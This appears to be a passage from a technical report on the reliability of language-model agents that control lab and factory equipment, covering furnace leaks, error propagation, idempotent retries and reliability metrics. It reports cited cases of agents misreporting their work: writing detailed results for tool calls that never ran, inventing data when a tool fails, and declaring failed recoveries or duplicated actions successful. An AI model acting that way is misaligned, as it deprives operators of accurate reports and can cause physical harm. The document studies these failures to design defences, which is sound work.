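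The standard for success was also fairly modest. TechFeed (2026), a Japanese news service summarizing a report by The Decoder, writes that the crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimized ones. A laboratory that needs large, even crystals would still have to improve the recipe, and models may be able to help. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement in February 2026 reported that a recipe the model designed for the Wang Lab at Duke University produced thin films more than 100 micrometers across, a target that earlier methods had struggled to reach, but it did not give the number of attempts.

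People still loaded the samples by hand, so the model's code controlled only part of the procedure. Schmidgall told The Decoder that nobody knows whether the recipes would work in another laboratory. They could easily fail there, because the model tailored them to one furnace. Describing the other furnace to the model and asking for a new recipe might work better, but testing that would require several furnaces with different tubes and gas systems.

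### A safer route to a MXene

The target in the harder experiment was Ti₃C₂Tₓ, a MXene. MXenes are layered materials made of a metal and carbon or nitrogen. Battery researchers are interested in them because they conduct electricity well and have a large surface area. Ti₃C₂Tₓ has three layers of titanium atoms with two layers of carbon between them. The T stands for the atoms that cover its surfaces, such as oxygen or chlorine.

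Chemists usually make this material by etching aluminum out of a solid with hydrofluoric acid or a similar chemical, which is dangerous. Growing it from vapor, by chemical vapor deposition (CVD), avoids the etching. The University of Chicago's engineering school reported that one CVD method made MXenes at least a hundred times more cheaply than traditional methods. But known CVD recipes use titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts with moist air. Human chemists had also found the route difficult. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Vapor-Phase Synthesis of Ti2CCl2 MXene* that the field had made little progress since the first report because the growth mechanisms remained poorly understood.

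The team asked Co-Scientist for a safer precursor. It generated 272 candidate plans, and the team developed some of the highly ranked ones further. The system selected hexachloroethane (C₂Cl₆), a solid that supplies both carbon and chlorine, and proposed its amount and position, the gas flows, the substrate and the temperature curve. After 25 rounds of experiments with human feedback, the furnace produced a layered crystal.

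The crystal resembled Ti₃C₂Tₓ under an electron microscope and in X-ray diffraction, which measures the spacing between layers of atoms. It also contained similar proportions of the elements, but the yield was low and much of the material had oxidized. Schmidgall and colleagues say they need further experiments to confirm the atomic structure.

A run counted as successful if it reproduced the layered crystal, whether or not that crystal is a MXene. If atomic-scale images showed that it isn't, the furnace could still make the crystal 68 percent of the time, but no run would have achieved the plan's original goal.

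### The leaking seals

When the team tried to reproduce the crystal, 11.5 percent of the runs succeeded. The researchers eventually concluded that the main problem was oxygen entering through poor seals, not the model's chemistry. After they cleaned the quartz tube again, replaced the sealing rings and improved the maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68 percent.

Jiqizhixin credits the researchers with finding the leak but doesn't explain how they traced it. The heavy oxidation would have been one clue. A standard test is to pump the air out of the tube, close the valves and see whether the pressure rises. But somebody has to suspect the seals before running that test, since the furnace can still reach the right temperature and the flow meters can still show the right values when there is a leak. The leak would be a silent fault to the software, like the broken conveyor in the simulated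 factory.

Other work makes the leak a plausible explanation. In 2024, Columbia Engineering reported direct evidence that traces of oxygen affect the speed and quality of graphene growth by CVD. Titanium carbides also oxidize easily. But the repair was a poor test of whether the leak alone was to blame, because the team cleaned the tube and changed the seals in the same overhaul. Residue from earlier runs might account for some of the failures. Replacing the seals first and cleaning the tube later would have shown how much each contributed.

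The account also omits the number of runs behind the two percentages. They could come from as few as 26 runs with 3 successes and 19 runs with 13 successes. Even with so few runs, chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference, so the improvement is probably real. Unreported changes, such as more practice at loading the furnace, could have contributed to it.

The case provides no evidence that Gemini could have found the leak itself. An agent given only the recipe and a list of bad samples would most likely have adjusted the recipe, much as Claude kept changing the pipette settings at Genentech while the sample filled with bubbles. A simulation wouldn't have helped either, unless it included a worn seal.

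### People on call

Automated laboratories depend on this kind of repair work even when they don't mention it in their results. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays through the night. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the staff attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

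The A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so an interruption holds up more work. Alerts help only with faults that the system detects, such as a jammed rack that stops the robots. A furnace leak can go unnoticed and spoil samples all night, and a fast laboratory will produce more bad samples before anyone checks.

People also have to check what the machines have made. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had autonomously synthesized dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Even if robots carry out every step perfectly, it can remain unclear whether they made what the researchers claim, as it does for Google's layered crystal.

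*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats the quality of a proposal, its execution and its physical validation as separate responsibilities. By this division, the leak was a failure of execution, the choice of hexachloroethane looks like a promising proposal, and the crystal's identity is not yet fully validated. The survey is similarly careful about ChemAgents, another agent system, which physically carried out six chemical tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. These results show that ChemAgents could execute prescribed work, but not that its methods generally transfer between laboratories.

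### How much of the failure belonged to the plan

A simple calculation shows how badly the first success rate would have misled anyone judging Gemini's recipe. Suppose a run succeeds only if the recipe works under the intended conditions and the furnace provides those conditions. If the two are independent, then:

success rate = recipe reliability × furnace reliability

If the recipe stayed the same between the two series, the repairs made the furnace about 5.9 times as reliable (68 divided by 11.5). Furnace reliability can't exceed 100 percent, so the recipe must have worked at least 68 percent of the time under the intended conditions. If the repaired furnace produced those conditions in only 80 percent of runs, the recipe's success rate under them would be 85 percent. These estimates are uncertain because the run counts are uncertain.

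The recipe may also have contributed to the failure. A good recipe tolerates a little extra oxygen or a slightly misplaced precursor without ruining the crystal. If Gemini's recipe worked only in a very clean tube, the plan was flawed as well as the furnace. The model couldn't have allowed for a leak that nobody had noticed, but it could have recommended a leak test before the first run, as an experienced technician might.

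The 68 percent figure comes from one line of recipes that people picked from 272 candidates and helped revise over 25 rounds, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini's plans work. To measure that fairly, researchers would take a random sample of the candidates, run each several times without human changes on a properly working furnace, and count how many produced the target. They would also compare the results with those of recipes by human experts given the same description of the furnace.

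The leak may even have affected the choice of plan. If the seals were already failing during the 25 rounds, good recipes could have looked bad in most of their runs, and the researchers may have discarded some of them. Their feedback could also have pushed the model toward recipes that compensated for the extra oxygen, which wouldn't necessarily be the best ones after the repair.

Regular control runs would help to catch this. Before blaming a new recipe, a laboratory can run one that has worked on the same furnace before. If that fails too, the problem is probably the furnace. But the control has to be sensitive to the same fault. MoS₂ would be a doubtful choice for detecting an oxygen leak, because its usual recipe starts with an oxide and may tolerate small amounts of oxygen that would spoil a titanium carbide.

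## How an error passes from prompt to machine

The furnace's main fault was at the end of the chain, where air leaked past seals that no software monitored. In the other cases, most errors began earlier, in the model or the software around it, and passed through stages that could have stopped them.

| Where the error begins | Example | What the next stage does | Where a check could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
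| Misread request | The microscope agent in Delhi starts a scan when the user wanted only a new cantilever setting | Runs the scan, because the call is valid | A comparison of the plan with the request |
| Wrong tool | Claude picks the function that moves an X-ray beam by a distance, not the one that moves it to a position | Moves the beam to the wrong place | A reading of the beam's position |
| Wrong argument or unit | GPT-5 passes 10 instead of −10 | Speeds the motor up | A limit, if the value is extreme, or a measurement of the result |
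| Outdated picture of the equipment | A digital twin still shows a workpiece that somebody has removed | Sends the robot to fetch it | A camera or sensor, just before the move |
| False success report | A conveyor reports a move it hasn't made | Goes on to the next step | A sensor that doesn't depend on the conveyor's report |
| Message distorted between agents | The factory's peer agents pass on a weakened diagnosis | Acts on the weaker version | A shared record that every agent can read |

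All six can pass through the software without causing an error message. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) suggests how common this is when agents design parts in CAD software. Of 151 failed attempts, 95 never produced a valid solid. The other 56 would have passed a check for valid geometry and could have gone on to a machine, but the parts were wrong, often because a hole or other internal feature was missing or the wrong size.

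### Wrong values that look right

The size of a wrong value often determines whether anyone notices it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. The results are still valid if the agent sets 1, but the simulation crashes if it sets 10. The worst outcome is if it sets 3, because the simulation finishes normally with corrupted results and nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

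Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often a wrong but valid value in a tool call makes the final answer wrong. Each model attempted the same task twice. In one run, software changed an argument of the first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. It did so after the model had written the call, so the model could detect the change only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, shops and medical records, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so these rates don't carry over to a factory in late 2026.

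Three language models judged the same answers and put the increase at only 2.5 points. They compared each answer with a description of the task, without seeing the correct values. A supervisor who reads an agent's final report without the underlying measurements has the same problem.

It is especially easy to give a valid number in the wrong unit. If a function takes a volume as a plain number, a type check accepts 500 whether the intended unit is microliters or milliliters. Putting the unit in the argument's name would help, and limiting the volume to the well's capacity would catch a thousandfold error, but neither would catch 60 microliters entered in place of 50.

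### Old positions and invented results

An agent may keep relying on outdated information about the equipment even after seeing evidence of a change. In *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 assembled LEGO bricks with simulated robot arms, and the bricks sometimes slipped after the model had placed them. When a two-brick structure drifted by about 21 millimeters, GPT-6 treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another case, the supporting bricks had moved by about 66 to 73 millimeters, but Opus 5 declared the recovery successful and planned the next placement at the old location. GPT-6 recovered fully in four of ten cases and Opus 5 in five of ten. More cameras might not have helped in these two examples, but the software could discard stored positions whenever something has moved and require a new measurement.

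The assumed layout of the robot's deck can also be wrong before the run starts. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists common mistakes in loading a pipetting robot, including a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong tip rack and a missing reservoir. Laboratories rely on the user to confirm that the setup is right. If the user misses a mistake, later calculations of volumes and positions can be consistent with one another and still not match what is on the deck.

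False success reports can come from the model as well as from a machine. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that processes X-ray data at Argonne National Laboratory. The gateway between the model and the tools sometimes dropped a tool call without reporting it. When the team asked for a comparison of two calibrations, models wrote complete reports, with a table of results and file sizes, about commands that had never run. The team's software now checks whether a reply contains a tool call and whether any tool ran. If none did, it withholds the answer and makes the model try again.

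This check proves only that a tool ran. Tripathi and colleagues point out that a curve fit can report success yet return roughly its starting value.

How a tool fails also affects what the agent does next. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from faults in 19 to 68 percent of runs and confidently invented a result in 6 to 26 percent. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented results in up to 38 percent of runs when a tool returned partial data, but usually admitted failure when it refused outright. An instrument that can complete only part of a reading should therefore return an error, or at least clearly mark the data as incomplete.

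### A simple model of a long job

Suppose a job has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happens in the others. All n steps then succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 20-step job succeeds 82 percent of the time.

Checks can improve this a great deal. If they catch and repair a share c of the failures, the formula becomes:

success rate = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

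If checks catch and correct 90 percent of mistakes (c = 90 percent), one step in a thousand fails permanently, and the 20-step job succeeds 98 percent of the time. Without checks, a model would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to achieve the same result.

An early machining study appears to show the decline that this model predicts. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Vogel-Heuser and Kovalenko, 2024), GPT-4 agents ran three simulated machine tools. A product agent requested an operation from each machine's agent and sent it the matching section of G-code, the instructions that drive the machine. The sections had no labels, so the product agent had to match each one to its operation. In 50 trials of each job, GPT-4 completed a two-step job, contouring and drilling, every time and a four-step job, which added counterboring and threading, 86 percent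 of the time.

The percentages imply seven failures: three wrong function calls, three operations that never ran, and one wrong section of G-code. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would succeed about 96 percent of the time, and the two-step job about 93 percent. GPT-4 would then have had only about a 2 percent chance of completing the two-step job 50 times in a row, as it did, so the steps probably weren't equally reliable. Contouring never failed, and drilling failed only in the longer job, three times. Those three failures could be bad luck, but Lim and colleagues link the rise in errors to the longer prompt. If they are right, p falls as n grows, and estimating p from short jobs will overstate the reliability of long ones.

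### Where the model breaks down

The simulated six-module factory is a harder test, because its orders differ in whether a machine is faulty as well as in length. Length alone does not explain the failures. All three arrangements of agents solved a 41-call order in every run, but on the 21-call order with the faulty conveyor, success ranged from 100 percent for the orchestrator to 40 percent for the single agent.

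The extra calls that the fault caused don't explain the gap. In the tests by Köhle and colleagues, the single agent completed all 60 runs that had no hidden fault, using at least 1,540 calls. If every call had carried the same independent risk of ruining the run, this record would put that risk at no more than about 0.2 percent per call. A 21-call order should then succeed about 96 percent of the time or better. Even a run of 88 calls, the most the single agent used in a successful run with the faulty conveyor, should succeed about 84 percent of the time.

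The calls weren't independent, because one cause affected many of them. The conveyor segment failed every time the agent used it, so retrying it was pointless. This also weakens the case for the 98 percent figure. A single retry reduces a 1 percent risk of failure to 0.01 percent only if the failures are random. When the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another route.

A shared cause of failure can also make a job more likely to succeed. Suppose each step again fails 1 percent of the time on average, but all the failures occur in the same 1 percent of jobs, perhaps because somebody loaded the wrong plate. The 20-step job then succeeds 99 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if the steps failed independently. Engineers therefore need to know how failures cluster, as well as the average reliability of the steps, to calculate a job's reliability.

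### What one mistake does to later calls

Later calls also depend on earlier ones because an agent builds on its own results. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (August 2026), Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues tried to measure this effect separately from the general difficulty of long tasks. They gave open-weight models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each call returned a number. The model had to choose the next tool based on whether the number was even or odd, then pass it the number. A wrong choice produced a wrong number, which affected every later call.

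The team scored each model both with a correct history supplied before every call and with the model's own history, mistakes included. On six-call tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 57 percent of calls right with the correct history and 18 percent with its own, a relative drop of about 70 percent. ALLaM 2 7B's accuracy fell by about the same proportion. Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 calls.

Length also reduced accuracy somewhat by itself. Even when Llama was given a correct history, its accuracy fell from 70 percent on single calls to 54 percent on eight-call tasks. This fits the suggestion that longer prompts caused some of GPT-4's errors in machining.

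The 70 percent loss overstates how badly the models behaved after a mistake. The scoring compared every call with one fixed correct sequence. After a mistake, the model couldn't return to that sequence because the correct numbers depended on constants it never saw, so none of the 869 later calls counted as correct. The team then rescored the same answers, counting a call as correct if it was right for the number the model had. By this measure, a mistake reduced later accuracy by 15 percent for Llama and 32 percent for ALLaM, with wide margins of error. The rest of the loss came from the wrong numbers themselves.

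The tasks were artificial and the two models behind the main result were small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models would perform on a production line. An agent running machines can also correct mistakes, which the test did not allow. If a camera shows a plate on the wrong belt, the agent can move it, and the mistake need not affect anything else. The two-condition design would still be useful in a simulated factory, where engineers could restore the correct state before each call and measure how much the agent improves.

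### A pump that has already dispensed

After a failed call, the agent may not be able to tell whether the action took place. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add 5 milliliters of acid to a flask. The pump adds the acid, but the network loses the reply and the call times out. If the agent repeats the call, the flask gets 10 milliliters.

The same timeout would appear if the command had never arrived or were still waiting in a queue. The table gives the final dose in milliliters for each response, assuming that a repeated command works.

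| Agent's response | Command never arrived | Command still in a queue | Pump already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Read a flow meter, and repeat if nothing has flowed | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Repeat the call with the same key | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The key in the last row, which engineers call an idempotency key, is a label attached to the request. The pump's driver records each label and carries out the request only once, so repeating it is harmless.

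*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a similar table to judge agents' decisions. It counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. Any other retry counts as unsupported, even if it works. This is a sensible standard for a pump, because an agent that doubles the dose even occasionally is dangerous.

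*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tests a layer of software placed around each tool. When a reply is ambiguous, this software waits, checks the actual state, and repeats the call with the same key only if the check shows that the action didn't happen. If the check is inconclusive, it doesn't repeat the call.

The team ran Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, half-completed actions and conflicts with other users. At the highest fault level, the added software reduced the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72 to 20 percent on the account task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task.

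The comparison favored the new software because the prompt told the ordinary agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full version. Its success rate was 80 percent, compared with 72 percent for the full version, and it produced duplicates in 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking. Mansoor and colleagues had to write the checks by hand for each task. A laboratory would need a check for every action, and a sensor to supply the data.

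Checking can't reliably stop an agent from repeating a command that is still in a queue. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this for any agent that can only observe and retry. Until a delayed command takes effect, every reading is the same as if the command had been lost, so the agent has to act the same way in both cases. To finish the job when a command is lost, it must eventually send the command again. If the first command was only delayed, and the delay is long enough, the action will then happen twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

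Li also ran 25,930 simulated episodes in which nine recent models used services such as billing and email. When only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5 percent of episodes. This rose to 56 percent when the request was still on its way and to 74 percent when the network delivered it twice. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In a version of the test where every service accepted keys, the duplication rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

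A key prevents duplicates only if the agent reuses it when repeating a request. Li found no duplicates among 432 repeated requests that kept the original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second. Liu and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can cause an agent to change the key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly, but having software attach the key would be safer, because the choice wouldn't depend on the model.

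Network software sometimes repeats failed requests without the agent's involvement. In Li's tests, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent because of this. Anyone connecting a model to a pump should find out whether the software between them repeats requests.

A pump can also stop partway through a command, which a billing service usually doesn't. Its plunger may jam after delivering 3 milliliters of a 5-milliliter dose. The idempotency key prevents a second full dose if the command is resent, but the driver can supply the missing 2 milliliters only if it measures how much has flowed.

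Stating a target is often simpler than stating a change. An instruction to move the plunger to the 5-milliliter mark has the same result however often the pump receives it. At Argonne's X-ray beam, a move to a position can also be repeated harmlessly, unlike a move by a distance. On the spray coater, carrying out a 20 percent speed increase twice would raise the speed by 44 percent.

### What each defence stops

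| Defence | Errors it stops | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed arguments | Missing values, text in place of a number, functions that don't exist | A valid but wrong value, valid calls in the wrong order |
| Reading back the state | False success reports, old positions, many unsafe retries | Commands still in a queue, anything the sensors don't measure |
| Simulation | Collisions, empty wells, many mistakes of order | Anything the simulation leaves out, faults that begin during the run |
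| Hard limits | Extreme values, whatever the prompt or model | Wrong values within the range, safe actions that are dangerous together |
| Human approval | Misread requests, pointless experiments | Mistakes with a plausible explanation, wrong information that the person also receives |
| Program generation | Variation between runs, mistakes that a trial run exposes | Faults that nobody anticipated |

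Tripathi and colleagues compared safety rules written in a prompt with the same rules enforced by software. They gave each of four models 50 dangerous requests to move a beamline's motors, using a simulated controller. When the rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 attempts led to a dangerous command, compared with none when software enforced them. Most of the 15 were very large moves or positions out of range, which are easy to express as numbers. The limits that Anthropic wants device drivers to enforce would suit the same kinds of error.

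Simulation can catch a faulty move but leave the agent to find another way to do the task. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an example on a real pipetting robot that runs Google's VERID software. The agent planned to lower eight tips into a trough of dye. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimeters and the trough was only 71.2 millimeters long. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips and kept the eighth dry.

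The new plan passed in simulation, but in the real run seven of the eight channels delivered too much dye. Mixing had left a film of dye inside their tips, and the film later washed into the wells and added about 41 percent to the intended amount. The simulation tracked volumes but not films on plastic. The eighth channel, whose tip had stayed dry, was accurate but looked faulty because it appeared to deliver at least 28 percent less dye than the others. Repeating the original procedure would only have made it look more faulty. The agent found the cause by mixing again with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, which moved the apparent fault to the first channel.

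In the same experiment, a communication failure interrupted work on the fourth dye. VERID's record of the deck let the agent resume from that point without pipetting the first three again. A record of completed commands doesn't show what happened to a command that was under way when the connection failed, so that command would still need a key or a measurement.

Human approval is most useful when the person has information that the software lacks, such as what the request meant. It can also be better than a misleading measurement. When the frontier models in Li's study had no way to check an action, they usually asked a simulated operator who could see what had happened, and they duplicated 13 percent of those actions. When they could check for themselves, they duplicated 28 to 31 percent, because they often relied on a reading taken too early. A real operator who sees only the agent's report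 would do worse than the simulated one.

Having a model write a program changes how its mistakes are spread across products. Suppose a factory wants 1,000 plates, and each plate requires 20 decisions that the model gets right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the model makes the decisions afresh for each plate, it would spoil about 180 of them. If it instead writes one program for all the plates, the program has an 18 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong program would spoil all 1,000. But a trial run on a single plate would probably expose the mistake, so the factory could fix the program before making the rest.

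Adding checks helps only if they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent. But a simulation and a state check that rely on the same digital twin would both accept a plan to pick up a workpiece that is gone but still in the twin's records. A camera pointed at the workpiece would add more protection than a third check on those records.

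## How reliability is measured and what the figures support

The formula for a 20-step job assumed 99 percent reliability per step. In practice, somebody has to choose a measure, run trials and count the results, and what the percentage means depends on how they do this.

### Six measures

Most figures from the factory and laboratory tests use one of six measures. In the last two rows of the table, n is the number of times the agent tried one task, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a total of a.

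| Measure | Formula | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | plans that run without an error / all plans | Includes plans that make the wrong product |
| Match to a reference | commands identical to the reference / all commands | Marks valid alternatives wrong |
| Solve rate | runs that complete the task / all runs | Hides which tasks fail and how badly |
| Extra steps | (calls used − minimum calls) / minimum calls | Often leaves out failed runs |
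| pass@k (at least one success in k tries) | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | Ignores the cost of the failed tries |
| pass^k (success in all k tries) | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | Needs many runs of each task |

A tool filter like the simulated factory's can push executability close to 100 percent without making the agent any better at choosing.

Matching answers to a reference is easy to automate, but many jobs have more than one right answer. If a plate needs five different blocks inserted in any order, 120 sequences are correct, and matching to a single reference would reject 119 of them. The reference can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including flawed answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser's team kept only the other 26.

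A solve rate avoids this problem if the evaluator checks the finished plate instead of the steps used to make it. But with that check, an agent that ruins three plates before making a correct one gets the same score as an agent that succeeds the first time.

Counting extra steps would show the waste, though usually only for runs that succeed. For example, the 258 to 292 calls that Köhle and colleagues list for the orchestrator with the bad blocks come from two runs out of ten. An agent that gave up on every difficult order could therefore look very efficient. The shortest route also isn't always the best, since it may skip a useful inspection.

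If an agent succeeds on each try with probability p, the last two measures are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pᵏ, the chance that all k tries succeed. An agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of at least one success in eight tries, but only a 0.07 percent chance of eight successes. The first measure is useful when failures do little harm and are easy to recognize, as when a model writes programs and tests them in simulation. For a production line, a measure closer to the second is more appropriate.

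### Eight orders in a row

The factory's single agent solved 93 percent of its runs. Someone who knew only that average might expect eight successes in a row 56 percent of the time, because 0.93⁸ is 0.56. (The unrounded average, 93.3 percent, gives 58.)

This calculation assumes that the agent is equally reliable on every task. In fact it solved eight of the nine tasks in all ten runs, and the ninth, with the faulty conveyor, in only four. Suppose somebody picks one of the nine tasks at random and has the agent do it eight times. The chance that all eight runs succeed is:

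(8 × 1 + 0.4⁸) / 9 = 0.89

The table compares the two methods for all three arrangements of agents. The last column shows pass^k, calculated for each task with the counting formula and then averaged across tasks.

| Arrangement | Average solve rate | Eight in a row, if all tasks were alike | Eight in a row, task by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 93.3% | 58% | 89% |
| Peers | 93.3% | 58% | 80% |
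| Orchestrator | 86.7% | 32% | 69% |

The single agent and the peers have the same average, but the peers' failures were spread across two tasks instead of one. The peers are therefore less dependable for anyone who needs the same job done repeatedly.

The right method depends on how the orders arrive. If each of the eight orders were a new random draw from the nine tasks, 58 percent would be correct for the single agent, because every draw would have the same chance of involving the faulty conveyor. But a broken conveyor stays broken until somebody repairs it. The agent should usually succeed while the conveyor works, but eight successes in a row become almost impossible once it breaks.

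The average also gives each task equal weight, although tasks don't come up equally often in a real factory. If the conveyor were faulty for one order in a hundred and the agent handled every other order perfectly, the agent would solve 99.4 percent of orders. An engineer can do this calculation for a particular plant only if the report gives results for each task.

### What a number of trials allows

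Ten successes in ten runs don't prove that an agent never fails. If it fails with probability f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, f is 26 percent. For larger numbers, it is close to 3 divided by n.

| Result | Failure rates still possible at 95 percent confidence |
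|---|---|
| No failures in 3 runs | up to 63% |
| No failures in 10 runs | up to 26% |
| No failures in 100 runs | up to 3% |
| 5 failures in 700 runs | about 0.2% to 1.7% |
| No failures in 3,000 runs | up to 0.1% |

The first row applies to any single task in AFMBench, the microscope benchmark, which had three attempts per task. The fourth row applies to QuEra's laser test.

The factory's 89 percent figure is therefore also rough. The single agent had no failures in 80 runs across the eight easier tasks. If those tasks share one failure rate, that rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. The agent would then succeed in all eight runs of a given task only 74 percent of the time.

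Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, about 4,700 are needed. In the simulated factory, the single agent's ordinary five-block orders took an average of 77 seconds each, so 3,000 of them would take less than three days. The same number of hour-long crystal-growth runs would take one furnace 125 days. Laboratories will rarely be able to test physical work on this scale, so most will have to accept wide margins of error or rely on checks that limit the damage from a failure.

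These margins account only for random variation, and they assume that the runs are independent. A thousand repeats of one order in one afternoon can't show how the agent will perform after the supplier updates the model, or how it will handle a fault that was never in the test.

### Failure targets for safety functions

Engineers who protect people from machinery design for much lower failure rates. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each higher level is ten times as strict, so SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

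Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, the strict end of that band. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Engineers instead combine data on component failure rates, backup components and a tightly controlled development process.

A planner's failure rate cannot be meaningfully compared with the standard's SIL targets. QuEra's script failed in 0.7 percent of trials, which as a number falls within SIL 2, but a failed laser recovery leaves a computer idle and puts nobody in danger. The targets apply to functions with one defined job, a clear trigger and a safe state to bring about, such as cutting the power to a robot when somebody opens the gate. A planner chooses among countless actions, most of its mistakes are harmless, and its failure rate changes with the mix of requests.

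The two kinds of figure can be combined. Suppose a planner issues a dangerous command in one job out of 1,000, and an interlock misses one such command in 1,000. One job in a million then ends in an accident, provided that the failures are independent and the interlock covers that hazard. Frequent dangerous commands would still be a problem, because at 1,000 jobs a day the interlock would have to act about once a day, and IEC 61508 sets its targets per hour of operation for any function that has to act more than once a year.

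If the planner is the only thing preventing an injury, it is performing the safety function and the targets apply to it. None of the factory or laboratory tests comes close to supporting that use.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, the second of which tests web searches and work with files.

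For consistency of outcomes, they take the share of successful runs on each task, p, and average this quantity over the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The formula gives 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. In the simulated factory, it gives 0.89 for the single agent, 0.85 for the peers and 0.80 for the orchestrator. With five runs per task, the measure is noisy, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

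Outcome consistency was low for all the models. They usually took the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Changing the order may do little harm in a web search, but a robot has to open a machine before it puts a plate inside. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The Princeton team introduced software faults, changed the format of the tools and reworded the requests. Most models lost little accuracy from the first two changes, but rewording produced much larger differences between them. The faults were ones an agent can see, such as timeouts and error responses, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent would handle a conveyor that reports a move it hasn't made.

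To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. A calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. An agent that discriminates well is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence after every job and gets 80 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its answers to decide which plates to inspect. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

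The safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. A language model rated severity as low, medium or high, which were weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. This weighting is hard to defend for machinery, where an unrequested scan wastes a few minutes but a crushed hand is a permanent injury. A laboratory that adopted the method would need its own weights, and probably a separate count of the worst events.

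### The same request ten times

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined what changes when an agent repeats a task. Each of six models did 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs at temperature 1. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model.

Yagubyan compared runs in pairs, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 on two measures. Similarity in tool order, based on how many changes would turn one sequence into the other, averaged 0.87. The share of arguments that the two runs had in common averaged 0.69.

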